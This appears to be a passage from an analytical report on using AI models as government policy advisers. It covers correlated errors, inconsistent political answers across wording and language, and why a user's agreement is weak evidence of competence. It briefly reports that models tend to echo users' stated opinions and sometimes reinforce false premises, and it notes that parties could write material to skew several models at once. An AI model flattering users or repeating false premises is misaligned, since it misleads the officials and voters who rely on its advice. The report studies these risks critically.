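The 63% chance of an error overstates the danger, because most errors in a brief would not change the decision. If the brief gets the year of another city's charge wrong, the mayor will probably decide the same way. Suppose that only one error in ten would change the decision. Each claim then has a 0.1% chance of containing such an error, and the chance that a brief of 100 claims contains at least one is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. A council that decided 200 matters a year on such briefs would decide about 19 of them differently than it would on correct facts.

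The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the real share depends on the decision. A small mistake can change the outcome when the arguments on each side are almost balanced, but hardly any mistake will when one option is far better. The calculation also covers only false statements, so omissions and bad forecasts would add further errors.

Errors tend to come in clusters, which the independence assumption ignores. Suppose the adviser took its hundred claims from ten reports, ten from each, and each report has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise correct. Every claim still has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the chance of at least one error in the brief falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. A brief with any errors now has at least ten. If all hundred claims come from one report, on average 99 briefs in 100 have no errors and the other is entirely wrong. The average is one false claim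 per brief in every case. Clustering makes bad briefs rarer but worse, and a mayor who checks whether the claims are consistent may miss the errors because false claims from the same report support one another.

### Three advisers and Condorcet's jury theorem

A sensible precaution would be to ask several AI systems and follow the majority. If three systems answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err. The probability that exactly two err is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the probability that all three err is 0.1%. Following the majority therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

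Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician proved in 1785, applies to voters who are equally competent, independent of each other and more likely to be right than wrong. A larger group of such voters is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. The theorem is the basis of one argument for democracy. It would also support governments consulting a panel of AI advisers, provided the advisers' errors were independent.

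Correlated errors have a common cause and affect several systems or decisions together, so they do not cancel out. If the three advisers always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third advisers add only false reassurance. The table also shows an intermediate case, where the advisers all follow the same source on 40% of questions and judge independently on the rest.

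| Number of advisers | Errors independent | Shared source on 40% of questions | Errors always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.7% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 4.0% | 10% |

In the middle case, adding advisers cannpush the error rate below 4%, because they help only on the questions they judge independently. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, in a standard statistical model, that the error rate of a majority vote among language models has a similar floor whenever their errors are positively correlated.

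Advisers can share errors without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other still rely on the same evidence or concepts, which usually pushes their errors in the same direction. In a more realistic version of the jury theorem, even an enormous group can be no more accurate than its evidence allows. If the best-known study of road charges overstates their effect, a thousand chatbots trained on it may all overstate it too.

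The theorem also requires that one of the options be correct by a standard that exists before the vote, and a pure value question may have no such standard. If ten of eleven models favour the charge, the mayor learns something about the models, but perhaps nothing about whether the time saved is worth the cost to the cleaners.

### How far language models share their mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so some overlap in errors is unsurprising. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. One of their datasets contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement may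 reflect options that would tempt anyone. More worryingly for a government, the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Officials have most reason to buy the most accurate models, but these may be the least useful for checking one another.

Buying from several companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a test in which models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

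Less accurate models tend to share fewer errors, but adding them to a panel can make it less reliable than its best member, because a majority vote counts every model equally. Condorcet's theorem assumes equally competent voters, and models can differ widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly and the weakest 58%.

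Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the overlap between every pair predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but a government that checked its AI advisers two at a time could easily miss the cases where all of them fail.

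Policy advice depends on forecasts, and AI models' forecasting errors also tend to coincide. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical of human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. The comparison with humans probably makes the models look worse than they are, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster miss in the same direction. A fair test would compare people and models on the same questions by the same measure. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, though the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

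### Advice to voters in Japan's 2026 election

The most detailed example of AI systems sharing a fault in political advice comes from Japan's general election of 8 February 2026. The prime minister called it at short notice, the parties published their manifestos only days before the vote, and some voters turned to chatbots. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* reports that the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* counted 4,700 election-related posts in January asking questions of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

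For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during the last week of the campaign. Each profile gave a sex, a region and an urban or rural home. Nearly all also gave a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on the issue the voter cared about most, which was one of twelve. The rest gave no opinion and served as a control group. These features combine to make only 1,100 different voters, and the researchers presented them to each model again on successive days. The prompt told the model to search the web and choose one of eleven parties.

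When the models had no opinion to go on, three of the five recommended the Liberal Democratic Party, the main party of government, in 41% to 50% of cases. The other two usually declined to choose. No model recommended the Communist Party in more than about 7% of cases, and the models had no common lean to the left.

A left-leaning opinion often changed this completely. When the voter opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution, the share of recommendations for the Communists rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, even though the Social Democrats and Reiwa, another left-wing party, also opposed amendment. Six other parties, including the far-right Sanseito, had given the *Yomiuri* the same answer as the Communists on banning corporate donations. Yet among voters who wanted a ban, the Communist share rose by 85 to 100 points in four of the five models.

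A fact-checker would pass most of these answers individually. A voter who wants to ban corporate donations and is told "the Communist Party" has been given a party that shares that view. The problem shows only across many voters, when one party gets nearly all the recommendations even though several fit equally well. The prompt is partly responsible because it demanded a single name. A more helpful adviser would have listed every party that fit.

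On relations with China, the advice was closer to plainly wrong. Two models recommended the Communists to many voters who wanted more cooperation with China, although the party had taken neither side on strengthening ties and two other parties had clearly supported it. The pattern did not hold for voters who wanted a lower consumption tax or more foreign workers, as neither view shifted any model's recommendations towards the Communists by more than about six points.

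Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the sources that the models could read. The Communist Party's website, which includes its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, is fully open, while major Japanese newspapers block the programs that AI companies use to collect text. The party's site was among the sources the models cited most, and they sometimes classified its pages as news media. For *Akahata*, that classification is understandable and perhaps correct, because the paper publishes news articles and signed editorials under a masthead.

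The researchers' results support this explanation only in part. The two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet they produced some of the largest shifts towards the Communists. In March the researchers repeated the test with web search turned off and added the leading models of the time. The shift shrank substantially in two of the original models but did not disappear. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 it was 43 points with web search and 42 without. A version of the explanation could still hold if the models learned from the party's open pages during training, but the experiment does not separate this from other causes.

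The experiment tested advice to voters, not to governments, and did not measure whether anyone voted differently. A minister would ask other questions and supply far more context. But a minister who wanted to check one model's answer would probably ask another model, as a careful voter would. In Japan, a left-leaning voter who did so would often have got the same party as the answer and could easily have taken that as confirmation.

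Someone could also create the common cause deliberately. Hall (2026), in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, expects parties to write their material for AI systems, as they once learned to write for search engines. Hall, who does paid consulting for Forum AI and Meta, proposes that election commissions publish party positions in a form that every model can read, and that newspapers license their work to AI companies. An industry lobby has the same incentive as a party, and a text that causes errors in several models at once could affect every ministry that uses any of them.

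### One system in every office

Institutions that use the same model share its errors, even without another common source of error. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan about two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate one that both share. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own. This is because two independent rankings contain more information than one. The same could happen to ministries if each made the reasonable choice to buy the best model on the market.

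Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless think that critics exaggerate the dangers. Critics usually complain that a person rejected by one algorithm will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without work whichever algorithms the firms use. This reply is weaker for benefits and permits, where an office typically approves everyone who meets a threshold. A person also cannot apply to a second government, and the nearest equivalent is an appeal. If the tribunal uses the same model as the office that refused the claim, it may well repeat the mistake. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) raises a similar worry that legal institutions sharing a model could all miss the same extenuating circumstances.

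A shared system may make no more errors on average than separate offices do. Suppose 1,000 benefit offices serve 200 people each, and each office has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. About ten offices will misread it and underpay 2,000 people. A central system with the same 1% chance would probably underpay nobody, but it could underpay all 200,000. The average is 2,000 either way. By the compounding formula, at least one error is almost certain with separate offices, compared with a 1% chance with the central system. Someone who cared only about avoiding any error would therefore centralise.

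The case against centralising is that harm can grow faster than the number of people affected. Charities and relatives can help 2,000 people through a bad month, but probably not 200,000. With a single system, the government's choice of supplier also determines who bears the errors everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that equally accurate models can give conflicting predictions about the same individual, so a person whom one model wrongly refuses might have been accepted by another.

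Errors that affect everyone at once are especially dangerous if they are also hard to reverse or hard to detect. A city can abolish a failed road charge and refund the drivers, but it cannot restore a neighbourhood it demolished for a new road. Mistaken approvals are often easier to detect than mistaken rejections. If an official approves an unsafe bridge, cracks may reveal the mistake, but if the official rejects a good design, there is no bridge to show that it was good. A slightly wrong assumption in a national pension formula could have all three properties. It would apply to every worker and take decades to notice, by which time many of them would be too old to save more. An error rate doesn't reflect this harm, because it counts the mistake once, as it would a wrong date in a footnote.

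Supporters of central systems can reply that an error in one system, once found, can be corrected for every claimant at once. By contrast, if ten offices out of 1,000 have misread a rule, someone has to find all ten and retrain their staff, and other offices may misread the next rule. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination and other faults may be easier to detect when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm than when they emerge from many.

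This is an advantage when someone is looking for the error and money can put it right. If a formula has underpaid people by £30 a month, a government with good records can correct the formula and send everyone the difference. It cannot so easily undo the evictions of people who fell behind on their rent in the meantime.

Finding the error may also take longer. When separate offices decide claims, a claimant has a reason to complain if a cousin in the next town gets more money in the same circumstances. A central system treats both alike, so neither notices the error. Auditors can make up for this by testing the system on cases with known answers, but those answers must not come from the same model.

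A government that rents its model from a company can change the instructions and the approved sources, but it usually depends on the company to correct the model itself. A new version can also introduce new errors in every office on the same day, and it may not remove the old ones. In Miyazaki and Hall's experiment, the pull towards the Communist Party was present in a model released in July 2024 and again in the leading models of four companies in March 2026.

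## Inconsistent answers to contested political questions

The second premise of the case against delegation is about inconsistency, whereas the pull towards Japan's Communist Party was steady. A consistent adviser gives the same answer when only the wording, the language or the time of asking changes. Even the best models don't always do this on simple questions with known answers. Consistency is an especially useful test on contested questions because it doesn't require knowing which answer is right. If the mayor asks twice whether to charge drivers and gets a yes and then a no, the mayor learns that the adviser is inconsistent.

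### Seven ways an answer can change

| What changes | How researchers measure the effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | Send an identical prompt many times and count how often the answers differ |
| Wording | Restate the question with the same meaning and count how often the answer switches sides |
| Direction of the question | Ask whether the charge is justified, then whether it is unjustified, and count the answers that fail to reverse |
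| Arguments in the prompt | Add a short argument for one side or for both and count the switches |
| Language | Translate the question and compare the answers |
| Model version | Put the same questions to an older and a newer model from one company |
| Developer | Put the same questions to models from different companies |

Some of these changes are sometimes relevant. A new argument may contain a good reason to change an answer, and an adviser that never responded to reasons would be useless. Differences between developers' systems matter to a government whose policy could depend on which company won the contract, even if each system is consistent on its own.

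The effect of wording is hard to measure because a model's answers also vary by chance. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) separates the two effects. The researchers took 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are online questionnaires that match voters to parties. One statement was that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate at the door. They rewrote the statements in up to six ways, four that preserved the meaning, such as using the passive, and two that reversed it, such as adding "not". Four small models then rated their agreement with each version from 1 to 7, thirty times. Variation in the ratings of one sentence across the thirty runs is due to chance, while a change in the average rating when the sentence becomes passive is due to wording.

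In the smallest Gemma model, ratings typically moved by 0.2 to 0.4 points by chance, by 0.6 to 1.2 points after a rewrite with the same meaning, and by more than 2 points after a switch to a different policy, so the content still mattered most. The researchers also counted flips, where a model took a clear side on both versions and the two answers contradicted each other. Flip rates ran from 0% to 27%, depending on the model and the rewrite, and were lower in the larger models. But the larger models also took a clear side less often, which may explain part of the difference, because unclear answers did not count as flips.

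*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which tests factual questions, warns that unchecked paraphrases can change a question's meaning. A different answer may then be correct.

### Nine models and 24 disputes

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of these effects. The researchers asked nine models about 24 political issues, including the war in Ukraine, Kashmir, the Arab Spring and China's treatment of the Uyghurs. They asked each question directly, then with an argument against the model's first answer, then with arguments for both sides, then in reversed form, and finally in the languages of the countries concerned. Each method used three wordings, and the majority answer counted as the model's stance. Another model labelled the stances, and 58 of the 60 labels the researchers checked by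 hand were correct.

The models' stances stayed the same under every way of asking in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55%) and changed under at least one in the other 98. When asked directly, all nine models took the same side on several issues. Alali and colleagues count 8 such issues in their introduction but list 11 in their results, including whether Ukraine was justified in the war with Russia (all nine answered yes) and whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified (all nine answered no). Some issues were hardly contested, such as whether women should have the same rights as men, and including them makes the models look more consistent than they would on more contested issues.

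Prompt language had the strongest influence. Two models could not answer the translated prompts, so the fair comparison uses the other seven.

| Change to the question | Stance changes | Combinations tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language | 30 | 126 | 24% |
| Argument for the other side | 27 | 168 | 16% |
| Arguments for both sides | 25 | 168 | 15% |
| Reversed question | 15 | 168 | 9% |

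The comparison favours language somewhat, because seven issues involved two languages and a change in either one counted, giving translation two chances to produce a switch. Even so, in 18 of the 49 combinations for those issues (36.7%), the model took opposite sides in the two languages. In the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini backed Greece when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues suggest that a prompt in Turkish makes a model rely more on Turkish texts, which more often support the Turkish position.

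Even very short arguments could change a model's answer. GPT-5 answered directly that demands for democracy had primarily driven the Arab Spring, but after a brief counterargument it answered that democracy was "not the main motivation". An official may write a one-line argument into a prompt without noticing.

A model's answers can depend heavily on who developed it. When asked directly, the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave answers that matched the Chinese government's position on all five issues about China, including its rule over Tibet and its claims in the South China Sea. Most of the other models gave the opposite answers. DeepSeek's answers stayed the same under every other method on four of the five issues, but two methods changed its answer on Xinjiang. By contrast, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 changed none of the direct answers on the 24 issues.

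Several of the nine models were small or already old when the study appeared. Mistral-7B, the least stable, changed its stance on 19 issues, but it is small enough to run on the researchers' own computers, and no government would choose it to advise a cabinet. GPT-5, the strongest model, still changed its stance on nine issues.

### Swiss referendums in four languages

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested newer models more realistically, by telling nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026. The main test used summaries from the official voters' booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so the translations were the government's own. Randomness was set to a minimum. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes, but Mistral Large did so on only 50%.

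Mistral's figure is worse than it looks, because the model voted against 83% of the proposals in German. A system that ignored the proposals and randomly voted against 83% of them in each of the four languages would give four matching answers 48% of the time. Mistral may have voted against fewer proposals in the other languages, and it may simply read Romansh poorly, since only about 60,000 people speak the language regularly.

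GPT-5.4's score may also overstate its consistency because its votes in German matched the actual referendum results 98% of the time. Most of these referendums probably took place before OpenAI trained the model, so it may have been recalling outcomes instead of judging proposals. Recall would make its votes the same in every language, but a minister would ask about decisions that nobody has made yet, which have no outcome to recall.

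Translating a question also changes its wording, so the effects of language and wording are easy to confuse. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. Only one of five models showed a clear economic shift between English and Spanish with the official wording, but four did when the researchers paraphrased the statements. A study that uses one translation can therefore miss a language effect or exaggerate it.

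These shifts are often modest. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models in 14 languages after telling them to answer from a given ideological position. Changing the language often moved their scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the political compass, but a model playing a left-wing libertarian still landed nearer to that corner than to the authoritarian right. However, a government acts on single answers, which vary more than averages over a whole questionnaire.

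### Identical prompts in Hungary's election campaign

Two free chatbots each gave widely differing answers to the same prompt. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) describes tests that the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a Berlin-based campaign group, ran before Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026. The researchers wrote five sets of political opinions, each copying one party's positions. They gave every set to both ChatGPT and Gemini ten times asking for voting advice and ten times asking for the percentage match with each party, which produced 200 answers. They used clean sessions and tested each chatbot on a single day, so neither earlier conversations nor a new model version is likely to explain the differences.

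Given a set of opinions that matched Fidesz, then the governing party, ChatGPT put the user's agreement with the Socialist party MSZP at 25–35% in one answer and at 60–70% in another. It also varied which parties it scored, including Fidesz in 90% of cases, the far-right Mi Hazánk in 70% and the satirical party MKKP in 5%, although all three were running. A voting advice application would return the same figures every time, because it compares a user's opinions with each party's positions item by item. The chatbots often gave percentages after cautioning that no exact calculation was possible.

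Some of the faults were entirely consistent. ChatGPT never gave a score to Tisza, the main opposition party, even when the opinions copied Tisza's positions. When a user with those opinions asked for voting advice, ChatGPT mentioned Tisza in two answers out of ten and named DK, a much smaller party, as a closest match in five. Gemini recognised the Fidesz opinions ten times out of ten and the Tisza opinions once. Simon notes in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority, but does not suggest that the chatbots affected the result.

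Liberties wants the European Union to regulate these chatbots more strictly. Its preliminary report gives one example of diverging percentages but no average, so it doesn't show how far apart the answers usually are. The full study, released in July, also found the guidance "inconsistent", according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026).

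Answers also varied by chatbot. EDMO's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* describes a test in which four chatbots were asked loaded questions, such as whom to vote for to stop "Brussels" taking away pension payments. ChatGPT and Copilot repeated none of Fidesz's inaccurate claims, while Gemini reinforced the error in the question half the time.

### Steady leanings and unsteady votes

A model can lean consistently in one political direction even if many of its individual answers vary. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 15,765 items from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and compared their votes with the parties' votes. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the right and far right. On social questions, however,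 the models were closer to moderate or mildly traditional Dutch parties than to progressive ones.

The researchers then reworded the instruction to vote in the Dutch and Norwegian tests. Smaller models sometimes switched their votes, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the larger ones in the study, were highly stable, and the overall leanings persisted through every rewording. This is good evidence that models' political positions are not mere noise, but weaker evidence that an adviser would be consistent, because the rewording seems to have left the motions themselves unchanged. Overall leanings can also stay the same when many individual votes change. If a rewording turns 50 votes in 1,000 from yes to no and another 50 from no to yes, the totals are the same even though the model has changed its vote on 100 motions.

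Many earlier studies, mostly using questionnaires, had found a similar lean to the left. According to Barmettler's review of them, the lean probably comes from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, since one study found that this stage moved models towards the opinions of liberal and higher-income groups.

Barmettler found that all 66 models tested on Smartvote, a Swiss policy questionnaire, fell to the left of parliament's centre. Neither a model's country of origin nor its version predicted its position. But on the real referendums, eight leading models agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire, partly because a yes or no answer replaced a four-point scale. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

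Barmettler concludes that models lean left on abstract questions but answer cautiously on concrete proposals with trade-offs. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the motions in Chen and colleagues' study were also concrete and the models still leaned left. The two studies also differed in the models they tested, the countries they covered and the amount of background in their prompts. A government that has read that a model leans left therefore cannot safely predict the model's next answer, or correct for the lean as a reader corrects for a newspaper's bias.

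### Inconsistency that comes from the measurement

Some apparent inconsistency comes from how researchers ask questions and label the answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 4,600 social media posts by politicians in 23 countries, asking about each post in seven ways. Five are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model agrees with the post or supports it. The other two ask the model to write a reply to the politician or a comment on the post.

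The researchers examined one model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, in detail on 2,000 posts. For 73% of the posts, at least four of the model's five multiple-choice answers agreed. Among those posts, the multiple-choice answer, the reply and the comment all took the same stance in only 48.9%. The model was therefore consistent in both respects on little more than a third of all the posts.

Two people then read 30 cases of disagreement, with three answers in each. In 22 of the 90 answers, the model agreed or disagreed only weakly, so a slight change in tone could change the label from "support" to "neutral". The model addressed a side issue in ten answers, said the post lacked context in nine, and refused to take a stance in five. The labelling model made three mistakes. When the researchers left out "neutral" and "not sure" answers, agreement between Gemma's multiple-choice answers rose from 49.5%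 to 68.2%, so many of the disagreements involved one of those answers rather than opposite positions.

This lowers the estimate of how often models contradict themselves, but it is less helpful to an official, because a minister who gets firm support for a policy from one form of question and a noncommittal answer from another has still received different advice. The posts were unusually hard because they were short and often machine-translated, and Gemma-3-12B is a small model. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer OpenAI model, did not do uniformly better. Of 100 posts by Russia's ruling party, it consistently supported 4 and consistently opposed 17.

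### Like cases and the power to word the question

Inconsistency does the most harm when a government makes the same kind of decision many times. Two people in the same circumstances should get the same answer about a benefit, even if the language of their applications differs. Researchers can test for inconsistency by changing only the name in a prompt. When Chen and colleagues attributed the same motion to different parties, several models were less likely to support it if the party was on the right, and the effect was strong for GPT-4o-mini in all three countries. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applies the same method to international conflicts by swapping the countries, and gives its worst score when a model reaches different legal conclusions on identical facts.

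A road charge is a single decision, so unequal treatment matters less there than the power to word the question. The mayor's staff could ask about a "congestion charge" or a "tax on driving to work". *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such wording on ten models, using ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The paired questions differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed ones. The researchers acknowledge that the terms are not perfect synonyms, but a model's position on which policy to adopt should rarely depend on them.

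A 4.2% reversal rate would be tolerable if wording varied only by accident, but an official who wants a particular answer can keep rewording the question. If each new wording had a 4% chance of reversing the answer, independently of the others, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about a third of the time. But reversals probably cluster on questions where the model is already close to neutral, so rewording would work well on those and hardly at all elsewhere. The official could then show the cabinet only the last answer and present it as independent analysis. This would be hard to detect because governments have so far kept most of their prompts secret.

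A fixed template would stop officials from rewording a question until they got the answer they wanted, but it would also give whoever wrote the template influence over every decision made with it.

### Human framing, steady bias and divided questions

Political scientists have long found that people's survey answers also depend on how an issue is described. None of these studies of models gave the same rewordings to politicians, so they cannot show that models are worse. Models are easier to test, because a researcher can ask one the same question thirty times in fresh sessions, while a minister would remember being asked before.

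The stronger reply is that politicians usually hear an issue described in more than one way. Before a council votes on a road charge, supporters call it a charge for clean air and opponents call it a tax on commuters, so most councillors hear both descriptions. A councillor who switches sides the following week will have to explain why. A model that answers a single prompt gets only the description its user chose. The prompt often includes the user's opinion as well, and models tend to adapt their answers to it. Officials could ask the question in several wordings and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning, but this works only if they want to find the disagreement.

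Another objection, which the examples support, is that consistency is not a virtue in a biased system. DeepSeek's consistency on Tibet did not make its advice fairer, and ChatGPT left Tisza out of its percentages every time. In the Swiss test, xAI's Grok voted no on 45 of 48 referendums, so a city that relied on such a system would rarely change anything. Grok voted no about equally often whether a yes would have been the progressive or the conservative choice.

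This shows that consistency is not enough, but it is still necessary, and developers can improve it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that a small model trained to treat opposing political sides evenly scored higher on average than the leading commercial models in the comparison. But treating sides evenly does not determine what the system should recommend when it has to choose. If training made a model's answers to a value question uniform, the developer's choices would settle that question for all the governments using the model.

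One objection is that varied answers may be fair when the public is divided. If 60% of informed people support the charge, perhaps a model should say yes 60% of the time. That might suit a researcher simulating an opinion poll. But a mayor who asks once would get a yes or a no, with no sign that the model could easily have given the other answer. An AI adviser could be both fair and consistent if it reported the division in every answer and explained who would gain, who would lose and what the disagreement is about.

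The variation also does not usually follow public opinion. No division among the public explains why "illegal immigrants" should produce one policy and "undocumented migrants" another. Variation by language comes closer to doing so, since Greeks and Turks do disagree about the Aegean islands, and GPT-4o-mini's answers taken together included both views. But a Greek or Turkish official asking in their own language would have seen only the answer that favoured their own country.

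## Why agreement with a user is weak evidence of competence

The third premise of the case against delegation is that people often take agreement as a sign of competence. In its simplest form, the reasoning is "it agrees with me on these issues, so it would govern well". For example, a Turkish official who asks about the Aegean islands in Turkish and gets Türkiye's position back may conclude that the system understands the dispute.

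An engineer who knows bridges has good reason to respect a colleague who keeps reaching the same conclusions, because the engineer is usually right about bridges and the colleague isn't trying to please. When someone tests a chatbot on politics, often neither condition holds: the person is less reliable on the subject, and the chatbot tends to agree with its users.

### Three agreements by Bayes' rule

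Suppose a mayor asks an AI adviser whether a road charge would cut traffic by a tenth, whether a rent cap would reduce building, and whether brighter streetlights would reduce burglaries. Each question has a right answer, yes or no, but nobody knows it yet. The mayor already has a view on all three, and the adviser agrees with the mayor each time.

Let u be the probability that the mayor is right on such a question, and s the probability that the adviser is right. If they judge independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

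*chance of agreement = us + (1 − u)(1 − s)*

Suppose the mayor is right 60% of the time and thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). A good adviser would agree with the mayor on 58% of questions and a mediocre one on 52%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each agreement multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 0.58/0.52, or about 1.12. Three agreements multiply the odds by about 1.39, which raises the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to only 58%.

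Agreement is weak evidence because the mayor makes mistakes. A good adviser often disagrees because the mayor is wrong, while a mediocre adviser often agrees by making the same mistake. A mayor who feels certain of being right overlooks both possibilities and counts every agreement as a correct answer. Such a mayor sets u to 1, expects a good adviser to agree 90% of the time and a mediocre one 60%, and infers from three agreements that there is a 77% probability the adviser is good.

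| How often the mayor is right | Chance that the adviser is good after 3 agreements | After 10 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 75% |
| 80% | 70% | 94% |
| 100% | 77% | 98% |

If the mayor is right less than half the time, which can easily happen on questions where the obvious answer is wrong, agreement counts against the adviser. The mayor cannot tell which row applies just by thinking about it, because a person who is right 60% of the time can feel as certain as one who is always right. Asking more questions doesn't remove the problem. After ten agreements, a mayor who is right 60% of the time should put the probability that the adviser is good at 75%, but one who feels certain will put it at 98%.

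These figures also depend on the mayor and the adviser making their mistakes independently. If the mayor's opinions come from newspapers and reports that the model also learned from, the mayor and the model will share some errors, and their agreement will be even weaker evidence of competence.

If a system always agrees, its agreement is no evidence of competence. It would agree three times out of three whether it was good or mediocre, so the probability that it is good stays at 50%. Suppose instead that the adviser repeats the mayor's view on half the questions and judges the other half for itself. A good adviser would then agree 79% of the time and a mediocre one 76%, so three agreements would raise the probability only to 53%. Its disagreements would still be as informative as those of an adviser that never flatters, because it disagrees only when it has judged for itself.

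### The chance of a match among five systems

The mayor may also have tried several systems before settling on one. A system that answers three yes-or-no questions at random has a one in eight chance of matching the mayor on all of them. Among five such systems, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (7/8)^5, or 49%. Among twenty it is 93%. A mayor who keeps the matching system and forgets the others will remember three agreements, even though that system answered at random. Trying different wordings or model versions has the same effect.

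Political opinions also tend to come in bundles, so agreement on three issues may be weaker evidence than it seems. Many people who favour road charges also favour cycle lanes and rent caps. If the mayor and every system each hold one of two bundles, a system that matches the mayor on one issue will match on all three. The chance that at least one of five random systems matches the mayor rises to 97%.

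Coincidence becomes unlikely if the mayor asks many unrelated questions. With ten questions, the chance that any of the five random systems agrees with the mayor on all ten is about 0.5%. But ten questions cover very little of what a government does. Governing includes noticing that a draft procurement rule would shut out small firms, or that a pension formula rests on a bad forecast. Someone can share all of the mayor's opinions on transport and housing without being able to notice either problem.

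### How readers judge a newspaper

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, study this inference in the news business. They model a reader who is unsure how good a news source is and rates it more highly when its reports match what the reader already expected. This is rational, for the same reason that a mayor who is right more often than not can treat agreement as some evidence of competence. But it gives newspapers a reason to slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs to build a reputation for quality. The slant can make everyone in the market worse off.

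The model predicts less slant when readers receive independent evidence about the truth. People can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but they cannot observe how much traffic a city would have had without its road charge. A policy adviser can therefore gain and keep a reputation by agreeing with people.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) show in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* that experience may never correct the error. In their model, people learn about one issue after another and never find out the true answers. They judge each source by how closely its reports match their own reasoning, which they believe is unbiased.

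A simplified example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Gentzkow and colleagues measure accuracy as a correlation with the truth, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose the mayor knows that their own reasoning has an accuracy of only 0.2. Even a perfect source would have a correlation of just 0.2 with that reasoning. The mayor therefore estimates any source's accuracy by dividing its correlation with their own reasoning by 0.2.

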